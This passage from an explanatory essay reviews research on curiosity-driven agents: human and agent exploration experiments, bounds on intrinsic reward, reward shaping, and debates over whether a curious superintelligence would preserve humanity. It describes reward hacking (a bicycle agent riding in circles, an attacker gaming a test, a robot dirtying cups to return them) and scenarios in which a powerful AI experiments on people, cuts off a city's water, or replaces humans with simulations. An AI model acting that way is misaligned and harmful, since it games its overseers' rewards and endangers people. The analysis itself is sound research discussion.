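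With two objects in the room, the agent reached a further stage in which it brought them together and played with both. It reached this stage when it predicted its errors 40 steps ahead, but not when it predicted them five steps ahead. Another version, which tried to predict features of the next image, never reached it, even with a 40-step horizon. Knowing the room without knowing how the agent planned would therefore not have been enough to predict where its interests would lead.

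The agent may have turned to objects because they caused larger errors from the start and it needed time to discover this, rather than because it had mastered movement. In one control version, the layers that processed images kept their random initial settings. This agent never learned to recognise its own movements well, yet it still spent 48 per cent of frames with the object.

The experiment also does not show whether the agent would eventually leave the objects. If it pushes an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the push, so the force cannot be inferred from the images. Haber and colleagues recognise this as a form of the noisy-TV problem. At the end of training, the main agent still identified the force correctly only 51 per cent of the time on the difficult test examples. More practice might have removed some of the remaining errors, but not those where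 the images lacked the necessary information.

### When an early choice changes the outcome

Training runs can differ greatly even when the agent, its reward and its environment stay the same. Burda and colleagues averaged the results of five runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They then made ten new runs with their best setting, changing only the random seed between them, and found a large discrepancy with the earlier results. They think the likely cause is that discrete choices, such as going left or right from the first room, dominate the results and produce many outliers. The earlier runs also used an older version of their code, which may have contributed.

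Scores could also vary widely between runs with the same setting. Agents trained on 1,024 copies of the game at once scored 10,070 points on average, but one run averaged 14,415.

A count-based bonus tends to cancel out the effects of early choices. If the household robot explores the west wing first, the east wing keeps its full bonus, so the robot has a reason to go there next. An early choice can still have lasting effects if it changes what the robot can do. For example, the robot might learn to open the west wing's sliding doors and never discover how to turn a handle. It might also fail to find its way back to the unexplored wing, which Ecoffet and colleagues call detachment.

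Burda and colleagues compared scores, not the order in which agents visited rooms or became interested in objects. Two agents could explore in similar ways and still get very different scores if one missed a single key. Still, their experience suggests that a few runs may not show everything a curious agent could end up doing. Engineers can train many agents to estimate how common each outcome is, but the next agent may still be an outlier.

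### What people choose to learn

Researchers have also tried to predict which activity a person will choose next. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, a single visible feature varied and determined the answer. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, players had to combine two features. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

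Each player made 15 guesses about each family and then had 250 turns to choose freely. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 could choose whatever they liked. The groups divided their free turns as follows.

| Family | Players expecting a test | Players without a set goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
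| One useful feature, one irrelevant | 19% | 21% |
| Two features combined | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

A brief instruction changed which family was most popular. Players who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family in which there was nothing to learn.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices with a score for each family:

score = a × (recent success rate) + b × (recent progress)

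The model measures recent progress by comparing the earlier and later parts of the player's last 15 guesses about that family. The weights a and b differ between players, and a higher score makes a choice more likely. The model fitted 71 per cent of the players expecting a test, and 74 per cent of the others, better than versions that used only success or only progress.

The average fit implies that the model typically assigned the chosen family a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. Even this may overstate how well the model predicts choices, because the researchers fitted each player's weights to the same choices they used to test the model.

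People also differed widely in the weight they gave to progress. On a normalised scale, the average weight was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many players must therefore have had a negative weight, which means they tended to avoid families they were getting better at. Knowing that progress affects people's choices is therefore not enough to predict whether it will draw a particular person towards a family or away from it.

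Players also differed in how many of the three learnable families they mastered. Of the 382, 140 mastered all three, 126 two, 99 one and 17 none. Among players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out difficulty. The second group more often got stuck on the random family.

### Leaving one thing and choosing another

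Ten and colleagues used one model for both staying with a family and switching. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) separates the decision to leave from the decision about where to go. Its 55 participants guessed where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge, and they could switch between three characters at any time. The characters differed in how widely their hiding places varied and in how often their usual spot changed. Participants received no reward for correct guesses.

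Poli and colleagues estimated progress from the change in prediction error between one turn and the next, a different formula from the one Ten and colleagues used. People were more likely to leave a character when they were making little progress. The effect was small, since an increase of one standard deviation in progress reduced the odds of leaving by about 12 per cent. The time since the last switch also affected when people left, but the character's novelty had no clear effect.

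Novelty mattered more than expected progress when people chose where to go next. If one of two otherwise equally attractive characters was a standard deviation more novel, the results imply that people would choose it about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent if it had the same advantage in expected progress. Novelty's influence declined over the game, so a forecaster would need to know how long someone had been playing as well as what they had seen.

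These estimates of progress came from a computer model, not from the participants. Poli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adults could choose among 64 games and reported how much they had improved at each. Their reports did not predict what they chose next. The adults tended to move from easier to harder games and to prefer new ones. People may be poor judges of their own progress even if it affects their behaviour, so asking them about it may not help predict their choices.

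### Novelty that no longer pays

In some settings, people keep seeking novelty when it brings them no benefit. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 57 people who moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on one of three discs below each image. They had to find a goal image five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them almost impossible to reach. Each person therefore kept finding the same goal, whose value the researchers had assigned at random.

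The network included a side area of 50 images with random links between them. After finding the goal once, people could return by the route they knew or keep searching for a better prize. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to search, and did so for as long in the last round as in the second. But some of those who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random area, although no better prize existed. Poor knowledge of the network is probably not the main explanation, since 30 of the 57 people could later draw the whole path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal.

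A model that combined a reward for rarely seen images with the desire for money explained people's choices better than models based on surprise or information gain. In the long run, an agent that seeks information should lose interest in the random area once it understands how the links work, but one that seeks novelty has a reason to keep going back, because each of the 50 images stays fairly unfamiliar for a long time.

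Modirshanechi and colleagues also fitted the model to two-thirds of the participants and used it to predict the clicks of the others. Its predictions were correct more than 40 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Part of the improvement between rounds probably came from people returning to the goal by a familiar route, which is easier to predict than exploration.

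The model predicted only one click at a time, with access to all of the person's earlier clicks. If it were right 60 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would predict ten clicks in a row correctly only 0.6 per cent of the time. Forecasting someone's interests over months would be harder still, because the forecaster would not know what the person had done in the meantime.

The studies by Ten, Poli and Modirshanechi appear to disagree about whether people seek progress or novelty, but the setting may explain much of the difference. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering new states and learning how the environment worked, while novelty was best for visiting all states equally often. How the rewards compared depended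 heavily on the environment. If people adapt their curiosity to the situation, a model that predicts their behavior in one experiment may fail in another.

*Novelty is not surprise* (2021) similarly suggests that what people explore depends on their aims. In its experiment, too, novelty explained exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did, but the participants were looking for a reward they knew existed. If they had been asked to draw an accurate map, seeking uncertainty might have made more sense. We may therefore need to know what people are trying to do before we can predict what they will explore.

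### Agents that forecast their own progress

A machine could make some of these forecasts itself, using its own record of successes and failures. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind, built from a small language model with 248 million parameters. Its goals were to grasp objects and to grow plants, herbivores and carnivores in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. In the main experiment it had 25,000 possible goals. Eighty per cent of them were impossible because something the agent needed was missing, and only 0.1 per cent involved carnivores.

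MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. It also keeps older versions of this predictor. If C(g) is the predicted chance of success at goal g, the agent estimates its progress as

progress = |C(g) now − C(g) earlier|

The agent usually picks goals with probability proportional to their estimated progress. The language model represents similar goals in similar ways, so success at growing one plant also raises the prediction for other plants. Simpler methods either track each goal separately or rely on an expert to group them.

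Gaven and colleagues tested the predictions on goals the agents had never practised. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates during training, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the largest possible error.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
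| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The perfect score for carnivores in the third column is misleading because that method predicts zero success for any untried goal, and the agents trained with it never learned to grow carnivores.

MAGELLAN was therefore almost as accurate as the method that used expert groups. But these figures measure how accurately the agent estimated its current ability, not its future progress. Like most such methods, MAGELLAN predicts that the agent will keep improving at its recent rate. If the agent's success rate has just risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the method predicts a further gain of 0.6, although the rate can rise by only 0.2 more. It can also miss a coming breakthrough, as any measure of past progress can.

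The formula also measures only the size of the change in success rate, so a decline counts as progress. If the agent's success rate at growing plants falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because it has been practising something else, its estimated progress is 0.3, and it has a reason to practise growing plants again. Its sequence of interests can therefore include subjects it had already left.

Even someone who could read the agent's estimates would know only the probabilities of its next choice. The agent picks all its goals at random at the start of training. Later on, it picks 20 per cent of them at random and the rest with probability proportional to their estimated progress. If it had three goals with estimated progress of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it would choose the first about 47 per cent of the time late in training.

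The overall result of training was easier to predict. Agents using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in all four categories, which no other method managed without expert groups. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying these results to open-ended learning in the real world, because they tested only a small model in a controlled environment.

In a further test, an agent partway through training had all its goals replaced with new ones and then continued under each method. When the agent had recently been improving at growing carnivores, MAGELLAN identified similar goals among the new ones, and the agent kept learning. It did about as well with MAGELLAN as with goal groups defined by experts.

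MAGELLAN helped much less when the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but was not yet improving at anything else. Its estimated progress was then zero on every goal, so it had to search at random among goals, four out of five of which were impossible. Expert groups helped because they put all the impossible goals in one of five groups, so the agent found something new to learn sooner. Until then, its progress estimates gave no indication of its next interest.

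## Can the drift be bounded?

Even if engineers cannot predict what will interest a curious agent next, they may be able to limit four things: the total intrinsic reward it can collect, the time it spends away from its task, its final behaviour, and the harm it does along the way. Several theorems give limits on the total intrinsic reward or the final behaviour. They limit the time away only if the agent loses some task reward by staying away, and most offer little protection against harm.

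### The information budget

Suppose the household robot thinks it could be in any of 1,024 houses, all equally likely. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. Call this H₀, and write Hₙ for its uncertainty after n observations. If the robot earns the fall in its uncertainty at every step, its total is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

Entropy is never negative, so the robot can earn at most 10 bits however long it runs.

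Another common version of the reward measures how far the robot's beliefs move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is never negative, so the robot also earns something when evidence makes it less certain. The unreliable lever, for example, opens the puzzle box either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The first pull opens the box, which raises the robot's belief that the rate is 90 per cent from 0.5 to 0.9 and earns 0.53 bits. The second pull fails, which returns the belief to 0.5 and earns 0.74 bits. The robot has collected 1.27 bits about a question with only one bit of uncertainty, and it knows no more than it did at the start. The budget still holds on average, because the movement a robot expects in its beliefs equals the fall in entropy it expects.

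A robot that considers infinitely many worlds also has a finite budget if it gives most of them so little probability that its starting entropy is finite. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses such a starting belief over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

The budget limits the reward but not the time the robot takes to earn it. If ten yes-or-no questions each halve the list of houses, the robot earns its 10 bits in ten steps. But if the houses differ only in which of 1,024 drawers holds a key, and the robot can open one drawer at a time, it earns about 0.011 bits on average from the first drawer and has to open an average of about 512 to locate the key. With the unreliable lever, it could keep earning ever smaller fractions of a bit forever.

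A task reward turns the budget into a limit on time. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of β points per bit, does not discount future rewards, and plans perfectly given its beliefs. It will give up at most 10β points of task reward on average, because its expected bonus is at most 10β points. With β = 2, that is 20 points, so if the robot loses 0.4 points for every step away from the cups, it expects to spend at most 50 steps away. If stepping away does not reduce its task reward, the argument gives no limit. The formula for count-based bonuses also gives no limit when the difference in task reward is zero.

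### When does information gain vanish?

A robot that measures positions and speeds must consider a continuous range of possible worlds, so its starting entropy in the sense used here may be infinite. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that the robot's information gain still goes to zero under certain conditions. The next state must equal some function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise of constant size. The robot's starting beliefs must give nonzero probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one. It must also be possible, with enough data, to distinguish the true model from models that are not close to it.

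Under these conditions, the robot's beliefs concentrate around the truth as its data accumulate, so it learns less and less from further observations. The value of each policy under the task reward plus the bonus therefore approaches its value under the task reward alone. This convergence is not guaranteed when the bonus rewards prediction error.

The speed depends on how complicated the world is. For one standard type of model, the proof gives a rate of

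n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of quantities the model takes as inputs, and α measures how smooth the true function is. With α = 2 and two inputs, halving this rate takes eight times as much data. With 20 inputs it takes 4,096 times as much. These figures are for data gathered at random, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

The assumption of constant noise may matter less than it seems. In a small demonstration where some regions were noisier than others, the estimated information gain stayed low in a noisy region once the model had plenty of data there. The assumption about the data is harder to avoid. A robot that never enters the cellar gathers no data that could distinguish between theories about it, so the bonus for going there remains. The proof also doesn't apply if the robot has ruled out the truth from the start,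 as it might if it assumes that the furniture never moves and people keep moving it.

### Rewarding progress on a hidden test

Most neural networks do not keep a list of possible worlds, so engineers cannot easily calculate how much uncertainty they have left. Mittal and Gupta start instead from a fixed test that the agent cannot see, choose or alter. They call it a sealed audit. The agent's loss on the test measures how badly it predicts the answers, and its reward after each update is

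r = loss before − loss after

The agent's total reward is its first loss minus its last, because the losses in between cancel. The agent can raise this total only by ending up better at the test than it was at the start.

A real test has a limited number of questions, so a model's score can differ from its true loss, the average it would get on endless new questions of the same kind. Suppose the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could become. The first score could be too high by Δ and the last too low by Δ, which gives

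total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

For example, if the true loss falls from 4 to 2.5 and Δ is 0.2, the agent earns at most 1.9 in total, however many updates training takes. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the argument with the proof checker Lean.

The size of Δ depends on how flexible the agent's model is. If the agent could become any of N models, the loss lies between 0 and R, and the test has n questions drawn at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ

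Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

With R = 4.6, 512 questions, N = 1,000 possible models and δ = 0.05, Δ is at most 0.47. For a network that takes a million bits to describe, N could be as large as 2 to the power of a million, which would raise the bound to about 120. That bound is uninformative because no loss can exceed 4.6. A large network may in practice reach far fewer models, but someone would have to show that it does.

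The theorem also fails if the program ignores losses, since the agent can then gain reward by forgetting and relearning, as it can with compression progress. It fails if the program scores the agent on data the agent selected, since the test then changes from one update to the next. And an agent that trains on the test questions can memorise the answers. Mittal and Gupta broke each condition on purpose, with 20 runs per experiment.

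| What they changed | Total reward collected | Improvement on a proper test |
|---|---|---|
| The program ignored losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| The agent was scored on data it had selected | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The model trained on the 24 test questions | 2.39 | −1.50 |

An agent can exploit a test even without seeing the questions. In another experiment, an attacking program proposed changes to a model and saw only the scores on a 200-question test. After 8,000 attempts, the reward exceeded the real improvement by 3.24, about twice the theorem's allowance of 1.64. Scoring each attempt on a fresh random sample of questions cut the gap to 1.37, and rounding the scores removed it. Longer tests also helped, with the gap exceeding the allowance in every run with up to 800 questions and in none with 3,200 or more.

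When the conditions hold, the audit limits how much reward the agent can collect and ties that reward to something real. It also determines which subjects can earn reward. If the test has no questions about the cellar, and nothing in the cellar helps with the other questions, the robot has no reason to learn about it. Engineers could use this to keep an agent's interests within a chosen range, but they would have to know in advance what was worth including. Mittal and Gupta warn that the test may leave out things people care about, and that an agent can satisfy the theorem without being safe.

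### Rewarding knowledge without changing the best policy

The audit limits the reward, but an agent might still neglect its task to earn it. Potential-based shaping protects against this by arranging the extra rewards so that they cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of the subject, describes a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for making progress. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting this reward repeatedly without reaching its goal.

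Ng, Harada and Russell showed a year later how to prevent this. The engineers choose a score Φ for each state, called its potential, and add the reward

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains reward when it steps towards the goal and loses that reward when it steps back. If the potential Φ is bounded, the added rewards over an infinite run sum to −Φ(first state) for every policy, so they cannot change which policy is best.

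This version scores where the agent is, whereas novelty depends on what it has already seen. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history h:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

For example, φ could be the number of rooms the robot has seen. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has seen 20 rooms earns 0.79 for finding another and loses 0.2 for a step that reveals no new room. Once it has seen all 50 rooms in the house, it loses 0.5 at every step whatever it does, so the added reward no longer influences its choices. Information gain already has this form when γ = 1, with φ equal to minus the robot's remaining uncertainty.

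Suppose the robot trains in repeated episodes and keeps its knowledge between them. Within an episode, the added rewards sum to the discounted final potential minus the starting potential. The robot cannot change the starting potential, so the added rewards can favour one policy over another only through the final potential. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it can rise by any given amount only finitely many times. Lidayan and colleagues prove that for every tolerance ε there is a point in training after which the best policy for the combined reward is within ε of the best policy for the task.

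The theorem does not establish when that point comes. When the robot has seen 48 of the 50 rooms, finding the last two can earn it at most 2 more points of potential. But those points remain available until it finds the rooms, so the best policy for the combined reward may still be to look for them.

In a test with 100 levers, one lever gave 10 points and the rest gave nothing. Some agents received a bonus based on a potential equal to the number of different levers tried. They tried more levers than agents without a bonus and still settled on the correct lever. Other agents received a bonus for the variety of their last ten pulls. They kept switching between the correct lever and the others because the bonus never ran out.

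In *Mountain Car*, a car in a valley loses a point at every step until it reaches a flag at the top of one slope. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it first has to back up the opposite slope. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of encouraging it to climb, with ten runs each. Agents rewarded directly for their distance from the bottom learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have stopped the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but did not help agents learn, possibly because they lost what they had earned by climbing when they rolled back down. The third method used a potential based on a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far, which does not drop when the car rolls back. Agents with this potential reached the flag sooner and went on to earn the most task reward.

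Lidayan and colleagues also prove a stronger result for systems that train one program to learn well across many tasks. Added rewards based on a potential over the history leave the best learning method unchanged, and no other kind of added reward does so for every set of tasks. Their test used two slot machines, one paying 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, with ten pulls per game. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever machine had paid first. The trained programs learned sooner to stop switching between machines, and they still reached the best strategy. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, the programs learned to stay with the first machine that paid, even when it was the worse one.

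An engineer could rewrite a prediction-error bonus using one of the potentials Lidayan and colleagues propose, which equals the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The agent earns the increase only when it beats its previous best, so it can't keep collecting reward by watching static or by forgetting and relearning.

### Taking the bonus back

Two related methods from 2024 give the agent an ordinary bonus and later subtract it. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) subtracts the value of all the bonuses on the last step of the episode. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can spread out the deductions, as long as it subtracts each bonus in full by the end and never before the agent receives it. The deductions have to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 5 points at step 10 requires a deduction of 13.7 points at step 110. An agent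 that foresaw this would gain nothing from the bonus, so the bonus can help only an agent that is still learning what its actions lead to.

Bahrpeyma's comparison shows that both guarantees apply only to tasks that end. Lidayan and colleagues also object to cancelling the whole bonus at the end of an episode when it represents information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. A later method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus at each step using the agent's estimates of task reward and bonus, and does not require the task to end. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept the benefit of the bonus, whereas earlier corrections did no better than leaving the bonus out. Its guarantee holds only if the agent settles on a stable policy, which is hard to ensure.

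In Bahrpeyma's classification, the usual count-based bonuses, prediction-error bonuses and random network distillation are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Even methods with that guarantee protect only the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find or never find. Training on stored experience can also stop the potentials from cancelling. This happens if the program keeps an old potential for the start of a stored step but calculates a new one for its end.

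### Harm on the way

Even after an agent has done something it cannot undo, some policy is still the best one available. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a serious problem for agents that are certain to find the best policy eventually. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. A robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken meets this standard, because nothing it could do from there would earn more.

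Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation. The proof assumes that the agent's rewards don't stay near the maximum forever, because if they did, the agent could safely stop exploring.

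An agent that must succeed in every possible world has to keep retrying every plan for as long as the opportunity keeps coming back, because it cannot rule out that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose the robot has poked a fork into a wall socket five times. In one possible world that matches everything it has seen so far, it gets the maximum reward for ever after the sixth poke, so it has to try again. After the sixth poke, the same reasoning applies to the seventh. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500.

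A finite information budget doesn't prevent this. BayesExp, the agent with the falling threshold for exploration, has such a budget. Although its guarantee is weaker, covering only average performance, Cohen and colleagues show that it too ends up destroyed or incapacitated if the danger comes up regularly.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always collect half a point, or try a second action that yields a full point from some unknown time onwards, or never. The agent assigns a 50 per cent chance to never. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever yield a point falls to about 1 per cent, and another attempt would not be worth giving up the half point. An agent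 that maximises its expected task reward therefore stops exploring, even though it may be missing something better.

The information budget limits the robot's risk of destruction if being destroyed would reduce its task reward. Suppose carrying cups earns one point per step and γ = 0.99, so the robot's future is worth 100 points. Each bit of information is worth 2 points to it, and it can find one by climbing a ladder to the attic. It will climb if it thinks the chance of a fatal fall is below 2 per cent. With a budget of 10 bits it will give up at most 20 points on average, so by its own estimates its curiosity can add at most 20 percentage points to its chance of destruction. Many engineers would find that far too high, and the robot's estimates may be wrong. The budget doesn't limit harm that leaves the task reward unchanged. If breaking a vase doesn't reduce the number of cups the robot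 carries, it can break the vase to find out what is inside.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent, called Mentee, that hands control to a mentor whenever it decides to explore. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn a lot. The finite budget helps here, because it ensures that the agent's chance of asking for help goes to zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

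Mentee's test used a grid of 100 squares, where some squares gave points and others were traps in which an agent lost 30 points at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, including BayesExp. It handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps. But it can still walk into a trap when it is not exploring, if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. It also needs a mentor who knows what to avoid, and a person may not know that about a place nobody has explored.

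### A task reward worth returning to

All the guarantees about final behaviour ensure that the bonus will stop pulling the agent away from what the task reward favours. This helps only if the task reward favours something people want. If the household robot earns a point for every dirty cup it brings to the kitchen, its best policy may be to carry clean cups out, dirty them and bring them back. Potential-based shaping would preserve that policy just as it would preserve a good one. A lasting novelty bonus might even do less damage, because it would sometimes draw the robot away from the cups.

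With no task reward, every policy is equally good at the task, so a theorem showing that the best policy is preserved rules out no behavior. The robot that has seen all 50 rooms would lose half a point per step whether it sat still, paced the hall or emptied the cupboards. Engineers can still calculate how much information an agent built only to explore has left to gain, but they would need another rule to determine what it does once there is none left.

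## Would a curious machine stay interested in people?

Curiosity would probably lead a powerful machine to study people, but curiosity alone would not give it a reason to look after them or to study them forever. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a sufficiently curious machine would want humanity to continue. Schmidhuber, who proposed compression progress, expects such machines to lose interest in people and finds this reassuring. How long a machine stayed interested would depend largely on how fast the reward for studying people faded.

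### Musk's argument

When Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to make its AI safe by making it as curious as possible. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his argument in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because humanity is "just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite.

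Musk has since repeated the claim. In late 2025 he added beauty to the list of things an AI should pursue, according to Particle.news's *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe*. In July 2026 he told The Economist that seeking truth and being curious matter most for an AI's safety, and that such an AI will probably foster humanity (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026).

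Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier in 2026, in *Elon Musk*. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. He said it will also be curious about where humanity goes next. Patel asked why it would not find robots more interesting. Musk replied that more copies of the same robot add very little, and that intelligence should grow in variety as well as quantity. In his view, eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny number of additional robots, and the AI would lose all the information that people would have produced.

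This argument is much stronger than the remark about Mars because it only requires people to be worth more to the machine than the resources they use, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe. Musk puts Earth's share of the Sun's energy at about half a billionth. Suppose a machine already collects the rest, and its rate of discovery is proportional to its energy. Taking Earth's share would speed up its discoveries by about the same fraction, so it does better to leave people alone as long as they add more than that to its discoveries.

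How long the machine stays interested in people depends on how their contribution to its discoveries fades. Suppose people account for 1 per cent of those discoveries in the first year.

| People's contribution in year n | Time until the sunlight is worth more |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√n | 400 trillion years |
| Proportional to 1/n | 20 million years |
| Halves every year | About 24 years |

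If people were ten times as interesting at the start, the last figure would rise by only about three years. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and Musk does not address this in his argument.

The argument also assumes that the machine has already spread through the solar system. Before that, people would be using a large share of the energy and materials within its reach, so it would have to give up far more to leave them alone.

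Patel also objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, yet they are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have wiped them out. In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he predicted that a superintelligence would watch people from a distance, as we watch chimpanzees in a reserve, and would value human civilisation as a sample of how life can evolve. The interview appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

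Many people would hope for more than this. Chimpanzees are still endangered, and the people who protect them usually have reasons beyond wanting to learn about them. Musk also told The Economist that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years. He told Patel that the idea is a matter of probabilities and the best goal he can think of.

### How long would people hold its interest?

In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber says he expects machines to surpass people at almost every important kind of problem within a few decades. He expects them to notice that nearly all physical resources lie away from Earth, and to build robots and factories in space. They will also be curious scientists, he says, fascinated at first by life and by the civilisation they came from, and they will want to understand both completely. Once they do, they will lose interest,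 as anybody does in things they understand. Other machines will then be their most interesting sources of information.

He concludes that in the long run people will have some "protection through lack of interest". A machine with no interest in us has no reason to seek us out, and most of what it needs is elsewhere.

Musk's argument therefore depends on the machine staying interested in people, while Schmidhuber's depends on it losing interest. On Schmidhuber's account the early period looks the most dangerous, because the machines would still be close to life and would want to understand it completely. Later, their indifference protects people only if nothing else brings them to Earth. Schmidhuber expects them to need matter and energy and to keep expanding, with trillions of kinds of AI competing for niches that appear and vanish quickly. If each of a trillion kinds had one chance in a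 billion of settling on Earth, about a thousand would do so. A machine that wanted Earth's metals could do great harm without being curious about people.

Schmidhuber's forecast assumes, perhaps wrongly, that machines can come to understand people completely. He and Herrmann have suggested that living things may keep raising new puzzles. People also have children and invent things, and they would change their behaviour in response to the machines studying them.

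An endless supply of new facts about people would keep only some kinds of curious machine interested. Once a machine rewarded for compression progress understood how fashions spread, it would get little reward from next year's fashion, even if it could not have predicted the colour. A machine rewarded for information gain might go on recording what each person ate for breakfast.

The machine could also stop studying a subject before it had understood everything about it, because another might offer more. This matters a great deal for the household robot, which has to leave the puzzle box to look at the attic, but less for a machine with computers throughout the solar system, which could study thousands of subjects at once. Such a machine would drop people only if it had a better use for the resources it used to study them. This gives Musk's view some support, but it also gives the machine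 a reason to look for ways of studying people that use fewer resources.

### How would it treat the people it studied?

Alexander accepts that a curious AI might find people interesting, but he doubts that they would benefit. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or it might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group.

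Even an AI that wanted to see people flourish would eventually see it, and could then lose interest. Alexander gives the example of scientists who have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to find out what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats would struggle before they drowned.

Curiosity gives a machine a reason to interfere with people. An agent rewarded for information chooses the actions that best distinguish between its theories, and watching people is often a poor way to do that. To learn whether a city depends on its water supply, it could wait decades for a drought, but turning off the water would give it an answer sooner. Human scientists have similar reasons to interfere and are held back mostly by laws, ethics and sympathy. When Musk describes a curious machine as a respectful observer, he implicitly assumes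 that it has similar restraints.

Alexander also doubts that the machine would need living people. He predicts that it would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and run simulations, most of them crude. The citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, for example, have little more than preferences about traffic, and the machine might satisfy its curiosity with something equally simple.

A crude simulation can only reveal what follows from the assumptions built into it. To find out whether those assumptions were right, the machine would need real people or very detailed copies, but it might not need many. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and a million people would narrow that to a tenth of a point. The remaining billions would add almost nothing to the estimate. The case for keeping everyone is better if the machine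 wants to know how a whole civilisation develops, as Musk expects it to.

To stay interested in people, a curious machine would have to prefer our civilisation to the others it could create. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Musk compares people only with rocks and identical robots. If the machine values variety, it can make its robots different from one another. It could also redesign people to be as interesting as possible, and Mowshowitz doubts that they would enjoy it.

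### Which kind of curiosity, and what else?

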